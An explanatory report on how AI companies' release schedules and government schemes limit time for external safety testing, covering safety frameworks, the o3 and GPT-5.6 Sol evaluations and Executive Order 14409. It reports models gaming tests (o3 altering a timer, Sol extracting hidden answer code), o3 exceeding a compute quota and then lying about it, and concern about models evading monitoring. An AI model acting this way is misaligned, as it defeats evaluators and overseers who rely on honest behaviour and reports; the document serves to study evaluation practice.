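# Whether AI companies' release schedules leave time for external review before deployment

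## How release dates are set and who can test a model first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each decide when to release their own. Before release, outside reviewers may test a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. This external review happens mostly by agreement with the company, and its length depends on how early the company gives reviewers access and how firmly it keeps to its planned release date. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that without access before release, outside evaluators cannot detect a dangerous ability until customers already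 have the model.

### From training to general release

Engineers first train a model on very large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks with a numerical reward for success. They save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides the rest of a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the internet. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company also argued for documentation earlier in the process,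 saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A company's internal tests depend on its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It provides for two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, have pass marks that staff set in advance, and apply to every covered model. "Deep dives" are slower and may include expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or assessments by independent evaluators. OpenAI says it relies on automation because it now releases better models more often and its tests have to keep up. Outside evaluation is therefore part of the slower tests, which the company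 uses when it wants more evidence.

Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. A separate Safeguards Report covers how severe harm could still occur, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced before the model's release that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

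Outside tests usually come late, because reviewers need something close to the finished product. Whether they come before or after internal deployment is less settled, and employees may already be working with a model before any outsider has seen it. The company may then choose a limited release to selected customers or partners, either before general release or instead of it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a recent example, in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, 2026 and planned to widen access over the following weeks.

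None of these steps has a set length. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no minimum number of days for the advisory group's review or for outside testing. Even so, companies usually have a release date planned by the time outside testers start. Charnock and colleagues list helping developers meet release deadlines as a benefit of short evaluations, and say a drawback of long ones is that they may delay a release. Until the company makes its final decision to deploy, it can move the date for its own reasons. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

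### Who makes the final decision

At OpenAI, "OpenAI Leadership" decides whether to deploy a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The *Preparedness Framework* defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. It may decide without the group's opinion, so the group cannot hold up a launch by withholding it. When the group asks for more work, it is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive and can call for reports. The board may reverse a decision if necessary, which on paper makes it the only body that can override the chief executive on a release.

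This text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. In its November 18 post, OpenAI still has both the advisory group and the board committee in place, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A separate document for legal duties in California and the European Union did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it introduced the new document in May.

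For the other two companies, the fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that first appeared in December 2025. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, jointly made the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the reports behind a decision before the company deployed a model, which gave them much less power than a veto would. Anthropic replaced this version with version 3.0 in February 2026, after the study's assessment period had closed, so the study's scores and its description of the decision-makers apply to the older policy.

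Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils. In version 3.0, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so readers of that version cannot tell which body has to approve a release or whether that body has ever stopped one.

### What the frameworks promise outside testers

All three companies mention outside expertise in conditional terms. OpenAI commits to working with third parties to test a model's capabilities if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It sets a similar condition for having third parties test its safeguards by attacking them. Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which it considers alongside other evidence. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that it would seek input from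 external experts while developing and conducting its assessments. It also planned a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether staff had followed the procedures. Google DeepMind treated outside input on its protective measures as optional and advisory.

Stelling and colleagues tried to quantify such wording by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't address it, 25% if it addresses it partially and with few details, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%.

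The companies' scores for involving third parties are among their weaker ones. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for having third parties repeat the evaluations, and both kept the choice of whether to involve them. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 had the highest score, 25%, for outside checks of their safeguards against misuse. All twelve companies scored 0% on non-interference, a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. By the study's calculation, a company that copied the best clause of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%.

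The researchers based these figures on documents taken at face value, and reasonable people could score a vague sentence differently. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. More importantly, companies sometimes do more than their policies require. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and OpenAI has worked with several. Companies also sometimes do less than they committed to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without the usual published account of test results, although it had committed to sharing them. In August 2025 it dropped an earlier commitment to have outside teams attack its safeguards. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much outside testing takes place. They are a better guide to what companies have committed to, which is so little on outside testing that a company in a hurry could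 shorten or skip the next evaluation and still comply with its own policy.

### When a rival moves first

The frameworks also have clauses that tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed something similar, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind added a provision of this kind in version 3.0, which lets the company consider how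 much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when it justifies a deployment.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already on the market with weak protections, one careful company that holds its model back removes little of the danger and may lose its position to the careless one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions. Stelling and colleagues cite other researchers' objection that once several companies measure themselves against one another, a single company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow.

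OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this slide. Whether it does depends largely on how well one company can know another's safeguards, which the advisory group judges from a review of other companies' deployments and from public evidence. The framework gives outside reviewers no say before the adjustment takes effect. Safeguards take time to build and test, so a company that needs fewer of them can launch sooner. A rival's launch could also come while outside testers are still at work.

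Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its framework had committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed the unilateral pause commitments, which had bound Anthropic whatever its competitors did. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with publishing extensive reasoning for the change, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. Publishing the reasons makes the decision easier to criticise, but outside reviewers have still lost a written point at which a safety finding would stop the work regardless of the competition.

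### Three kinds of reviewer

Government bodies are the reviewers with the closest ties to national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They can bring knowledge that a company lacks. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. But voluntary agreements do not give these bodies the right to demand a model or forbid its release.

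Private evaluators include METR, which measures what AI systems can do with little human help, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. They bring specialised tests and can compare models from several companies, but they depend on each company for access and must accept its confidentiality terms. Sometimes they must take the company's word for things they would rather check. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI admitted embedded assessors to its offices in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but even they face limits on what they can publish. Under the terms that Apollo Research announced, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the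 removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain to readers how a removal affects its conclusions.

Early customers, or trusted partners, are organisations that receive a model before general release. They use it on their own systems and problems, often at a scale no test team could match. They may find faults that a prepared test would miss. OpenAI lists gradually widening access, while monitoring for abuse, as one of its possible safeguards. But these customers have their own work to do and no duty to look for dangers or publish what they find. By the time they start, the company has also decided to give outsiders access to the model. Their experience can still affect the date of general release if the company waits long enough to hear about it.

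### Briefing, access and authority

News reports often say that officials have "seen" a coming model, which can mean very different things. In a pre-release briefing, the company presents the model and the results it has selected. Officials can ask questions but cannot run their own tests. Some promises in the frameworks require no more than this, so a company can keep them without giving outsiders access to the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to notifying a US government body if a model needed protections above "ASL-2", the lower of the two safeguard levels that the policy set out in detail. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a material risk to public safety.

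Reviewers have testing access when they can put their own questions to a model and examine the answers. This is separate from authority over the release date. An evaluator may have a month with a model and no say in when it is released, and a regulator with the power to delay the release may have seen only the company's slides. The same four questions therefore apply to every case: how much notice reviewers had, how long they could use a near-final model, what they could see, and whether their findings could change the release date.

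In an invented example, a company plans a general release for June 11 and gives an outside evaluator the model on the morning of June 1, ten days earlier. On the morning of June 6, the engineers replace it with a new version trained to refuse more dangerous requests. Customers will receive the new version, so the evaluator has at most five days to test it before release.

**Notice** is the time from when reviewers learn of a coming release to the release itself. Suppose the company told the evaluator about the release on May 28. The evaluator then has two weeks' notice, but only four days to find staff, reserve computers and adapt tests before the model arrives. It gets no notice of the June 6 change, and a test plan built around the first version may not suit the changed model.

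**The access window** is the number of days an outside reviewer can use a near-final model before release. In the example, it is nominally ten days, but if the new version behaves very differently, the evaluator has only five days with the model that customers will get. A six-day series of tests would not fit before or after the model changes.

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Drawing on evaluators' reports and expert discussion, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests, and tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. They also see a problem with long windows, because a model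 may change a great deal over 20 business days. A longer window therefore helps only if enough of it falls after the last important change.

**Depth of access** covers both what reviewers can do with the model and what the company tells them about it. With black-box access, reviewers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internal computations, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or lets reviewers train the model further on chosen data. White-box access gives reviewers full access to the internals. Companies can also provide a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Deeper access makes results more reliable but raises the risk that trade secrets or attack methods leak.

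Suppose the evaluator had the helpful-only version until June 5 and only the ordinary version afterwards. The share of dangerous requests that the model answers then falls from 40% to 4%. The new training may have removed the dangerous knowledge, or the model may still have all of it but refuse to share it unless a request is cleverly worded. A helpful-only copy of the new version would help the evaluator determine which explanation is right, but the evaluator does not have one.

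**Power over the date** concerns what happens after a bad result. On June 9, the evaluator finds a wording that defeats the new refusals in most attempts. Under an ordinary voluntary arrangement, the evaluator reports this to the company, whose leadership can either fix the fault and postpone the launch, or launch on June 11 and mention the problem in its published test results. The evaluator can object, and can publish if the contract allows it. If the contract had also required the ten days to restart after any substantial change to the model, the change on June 6 would have postponed the release to June 16 without anyone needing a veto, even before the evaluator had found anything.

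## OpenAI's o3 in 2025: outside testers with days or weeks

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. Both models reason at length before they answer. The company had announced o3 nearly four months earlier, on December 20, 2024, and said then that it was starting safety tests. METR, the only outside tester whose schedule is public, worked on the models for 15 days. Five days before the launch, a newspaper report on shortened testing started a dispute over whether such periods are long enough.

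### The Financial Times report

On April 11, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. The article relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says testers normally had several months before, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some of the new testing periods were less than a week. The sources blamed competition with other developers.

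Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that one person told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is one anonymous person's recollection about a much older model, and OpenAI has since automated many of its tests. Still, METR's 15 days would have been too short to find a problem that takes two months to discover.

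The sources also complained about what the tests left out. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse by fine-tuning copies of its models, for example on biological data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that, according to the newspaper, OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. Such tests need custom datasets and outside experts, so they are hard to fit into a short schedule.

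Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests and said that no standard required this kind of fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum testing time. In the replies the press reported, OpenAI did not deny that testers had only days.

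### What the outside testers found

OpenAI names five outside testers in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document that describes the models' safety tests. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its own. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. o3's time horizon was about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model's and above METR's projection from earlier trends.

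METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of task attempts. In one task, the model had to make code run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

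Apollo Research tested whether the models would deceive people to reach a goal. In one test, o3 was given 100 computing credits and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, claimed to have stayed within the limit. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm and suggested examining the model's internal reasoning as a further step. The length of Apollo's access is not public.

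Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI tested those areas as well as chemical weapons and autonomy, and examined an early version of the safeguards.

METR's 15 days do not contradict the Financial Times report, because its sources included OpenAI staff as well as outsiders, and different testers may have had different periods. The 15 days also include work on earlier checkpoints, so they do not show how long anyone had the released version. If these were calendar days, METR had little more than half of the 20 business days that the European code of practice treats as appropriate.

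### What an evaluator does with the time

An evaluator first signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the model through the company's servers and fits it into a scaffold. Some early failures come from this setup rather than the model, such as when a tool doesn't respond or the scaffold misreads an answer. The evaluator has to find and fix these problems before treating a low score as evidence that the model lacks an ability.

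Next, testers need tasks, each with instructions, a computing environment and a way to score the result. Existing tasks may be too easy for a new model or may contain a loophole that older models never found. o3 exploited a loophole of this kind when it tampered with the timer in METR's test. A programmer has to change the environment to close the loophole, then run the task again.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, takes longer to plan because nobody knows beforehand how much ability there is to find. The evaluator tries other prompts, better tools or more attempts, and checks whether the scores keep rising. METR ran into this problem in 2024 with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, and ten days was apparently too little time to fix the spurious failures. METR concluded that it "could not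 confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview and its smaller version. That upper limit is often what matters most for a safety decision, because a low score shows only what the model did under the test conditions.

The evaluator must also read transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. They show whether the model failed for lack of ability, refused, or got the right answer by cheating. Software can flag suspicious runs, but people have to decide what counts as cheating and check borderline cases.

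Repeating a task more times gives a more precise estimate of how often a model succeeds. If a model solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. If the company then supplies a changed version, the evaluator must repeat at least some of these runs, because the old results may no longer apply.

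OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of any unreleased version as confidential, including snapshots that are never released. An evaluator who tested only an early checkpoint may therefore still need OpenAI's approval to publish after the finished model is released. Evaluators can give the company early results before the full report is ready, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did in their joint test of OpenAI's o1.

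In a few days, a prepared team can connect the model, run its existing tests once and read a sample of the transcripts. It cannot build new tasks or keep improving the scaffold until the scores level off. If the model changes on the fourth day, the team may not have time to repeat the tests. It can still report any danger it finds, but it has little basis for saying that a danger is absent.

### Shorter and longer windows compared

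The January 2026 paper on external access by Charnock and colleagues explains the trade-off most fully. In windows of one to three weeks, they expect evaluators to rely on basic prompting, known attacks and public benchmarks, which can roughly indicate whether a model is near a danger threshold. Short windows fit release deadlines, occupy the developer's staff only briefly, and give governments and customers some assurance before release.

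With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, debug them and sample its answers more often. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, and the reduction in false alarms gives developers their own reason to allow more time. However, developers must supervise the evaluators for longer, and because the model may keep changing, evaluators may spend a month testing a version that customers never use.

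The paper also treats other kinds of access as a partial remedy for short testing time. Seeing the model's next-word probabilities, for example, reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs, and background documents can help the evaluator interpret results faster. The remedy is partial because a team with a week may have no time to read a large set of documents, and deeper access usually takes more time to use.

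The paper's evidence is limited because Charnock and colleagues reviewed published reports and consulted experts, rather than comparing what teams found when given the same model for different periods. They cite METR's report on o3 for the claim that evaluators usually lack time to adapt methods or repeat failed tests in three weeks or less, so the paper is only partly independent support for METR's complaint. They also assume a fixed number of evaluators, although a larger team could do some of the work in parallel.

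The proposed access levels are not entirely consistent either. The lowest level includes at least 20 business days, but according to the accompanying text, evaluators at this level have too little time to repeat tests or design their own. The paper is more convincing about which kinds of work a short window prevents than about exactly how many days that work needs.

### How far OpenAI's case answers the evaluators

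Automation is OpenAI's strongest argument for shorter testing. The company ran automated tests throughout o3's training and on intermediate checkpoints, and again on the versions it was considering for launch. This is a good way to check whether a late change has altered a known capability, and no outside team could repeat so many tests by hand. It works less well for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. METR's findings also show that automated scores can be wrong until someone notices a problem, such as o3 changing the timer.

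Testing earlier checkpoints lets outsiders start sooner without delaying the launch. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee called the practice bad, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Readers cannot resolve this disagreement from the published results. For instance, OpenAI gave outside testers several checkpoints for tests of image-related risks and then grouped the results.

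How much the difference between versions matters depends on the purpose of the test. On OpenAI's long biological-risk questions, versions of o3 without refusal training scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused all the operational planning steps. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about a model's capabilities from an earlier or less restricted version, but they need the version that customers will get to test whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI says that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and launch candidates. That arrangement is sensible if assessors have the launch candidates long enough to repeat the important tests, but how long they had them for o3 is not public.

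A short evaluation is also easier to defend when the new model is a small step from one the evaluators already know. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, to be a low-risk incremental improvement, partly based on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. o3 was harder to treat as a small step because its time horizon exceeded METR's projections.

Monitoring after release can catch problems that earlier tests miss. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited and monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's deployment tests had missed. A few more weeks of the same tests might not have caught it. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can foresee everything and that developers also need monitoring and a way to suspend or roll back a model.

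METR agrees with part of this. When it reported on o3, it said testing before deployment was insufficient on its own. But monitoring cannot replace testing before deployment. OpenAI made its discovery while only a limited group inside the company was using the model. Withdrawing a model after a general release would not recover weapon instructions that someone had already copied.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through fine-tuning. It shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. That would have been much harder to do in the last days before a launch.

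### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time needed now

By June 2026, an evaluator could have much better access than evaluators had for o3 and still not get a firm result. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It tested the model on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

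The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because METR had no data for several of the longest tasks after discarding the attempts, and those tasks are the most informative about a model this capable. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion partly on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

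METR does not say how long it had the model, so its trouble cannot be attributed to a short window alone. The trouble does suggest that evaluations now require more work. Evaluators must examine more suspicious runs, and since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, they would need to repeat tests with different instructions to measure the effect. They also need longer tasks. Timing a person on a 70-hour task takes almost two weeks of work, so evaluators would have to build and time such tasks before a new model arrives. A 20-business-day window is therefore realistic only for a team that has done this preparation between releases.

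More time would not solve every problem if testers still had only the same remote access to a model. METR worries that future models may seem better behaved because they have learned to evade monitoring. It says that traditional testing before deployment cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

The public knew about o3 almost four months before its release in 2025, but it is not public how much notice of the release date OpenAI gave its outside testers. METR tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days. It is not public how long the other testers had access, or how long anyone had with a near-final version. Testers received early checkpoints and launch candidates, METR saw selected internal results, and UK AISI saw an early version of the safeguards. No tester is known to have had the power to delay the release, and there is no public sign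 that their findings changed the release date.

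## Executive Order 14409: a voluntary window of up to 30 days

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary scheme for AI companies to show their strongest models to the US government before other organisations receive them. The government can have a model for up to 30 days. Federal testers were already examining unreleased models under agreements between the companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

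### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Each company agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noted that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

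Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The fullest public account of CAISI's work is a short announcement from NIST, its parent institute, titled *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

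This record shows that large developers will hand over unreleased models, sometimes in their least restricted form, without a law requiring it. It shows much less about how much time reviewers get. NIST did not list the models or say how long CAISI had each one, and it did not mention any release that a company postponed because of a finding. The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret, because the agreements cover tests both before and after release and NIST did not count them separately.

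### From a 90-day draft to the signed order

The order came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, alarmed officials and the financial industry. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours before. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

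CNN had seen a May draft with a 90-day review period, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Industry sources told CNN that many AI companies wanted a shorter period because models were developing so quickly. The new version cut the period to 30 days. A June 1 meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials helped push it through, and Trump signed it the next day.

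The companies had a point about timing, since a model can change a great deal in 90 days, but they also had an obvious interest in a shorter wait. Thirty days is twice as long as METR had to test o3, and its 20 to 22 weekdays are about what the European code of practice treats as appropriate. However, the order sets 30 days only as an upper limit.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) 60 days, until August 1, to build the scheme. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST.

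The departments' first task was to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order's definition if it scored below the threshold.

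The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks. It isn't entirely clear what this determination includes. The preceding sentence in the order is about where to set the threshold. Under a later clause, developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is covered, but the clause doesn't name the official who answers. The most natural reading is that the director decides both. The order does not require the director to consult NIST, and it does not mention CAISI, although Gizmodo describes CAISI as the federal government's main AI testing unit.

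The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can find out whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" on terms that protect the company's secrets. The company and the government then together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. This early access is largely for defence. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operator would want to find and fix them before an attacker has the same model. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models for this reason.

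Section 3 ends by ruling out its use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under section 3 but not their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Later in June, for example, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

### When the 30 days begin and end

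The 30 days run up to the date on which the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be weeks before general release. Many reports omitted this detail. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* says access begins 30 days before public release, which changes the end point and treats the maximum as a fixed period. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* keeps "up to" but ends the period at "release", after describing the scheme as one for sharing models before the public gets them. Tom's Hardware came closer with "before any wider release". The Congressional Research Service correctly mentioned the trusted partners but described "a window of 30 days", omitting that 30 days is the maximum.

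Under the order, the 30 days end when a developer releases a model to trusted partners. JURIST's version incorrectly has them end at general release. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on March 15, 2027 and to everyone else on April 12. Under the order, government access could begin as early as February 13. Under JURIST's version, the earliest date would be March 13, four weeks later and only two days before the partners got the model. The order does not specify how the period works for a company that goes straight to general release.

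Suppose the developer asks on February 1 whether its model is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer, and the answer comes on February 23. Agreeing on security terms and setting up the system takes another five days, so testing starts on February 28 and the government has 15 days. If the developer had waited until March 8 to open access, the government would have had seven. Both periods fit the order's "up to 30 days", which sets no minimum.

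On March 12 the testers discover that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The company may postpone the partner release, or it may go ahead on March 15 and include operators of those systems among the first partners. Going ahead could well be better for security, since the operators would have four weeks to repair their systems before general release. But the order does not provide for a second review after those four weeks, and it leaves open whether the government keeps its access during them. The company could also change the model substantially on April 5 without having to show anyone the new version.

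The 30-day limit applies to access under the framework. CAISI's separate agreements have no publicly known time limit, so CAISI could in principle begin testing earlier. The government has not published the terms that determine whether the two arrangements overlap in this way.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text, though neither outlet explained the difference.

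Officials went through the framework with invited companies on August 4. Staff from Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, attended the meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies that took part.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Various officials would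 take part in the review, rather than a single office. Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the public version, so a company may have to hold back a nearly finished product to give the government the full 30 days.

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is a large gap. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so review before release matters more for open models. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion seems to come from the framework. One practical reason is that some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over a company in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the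 right tool" for these models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That does not explain why American developers of open models should be excluded.

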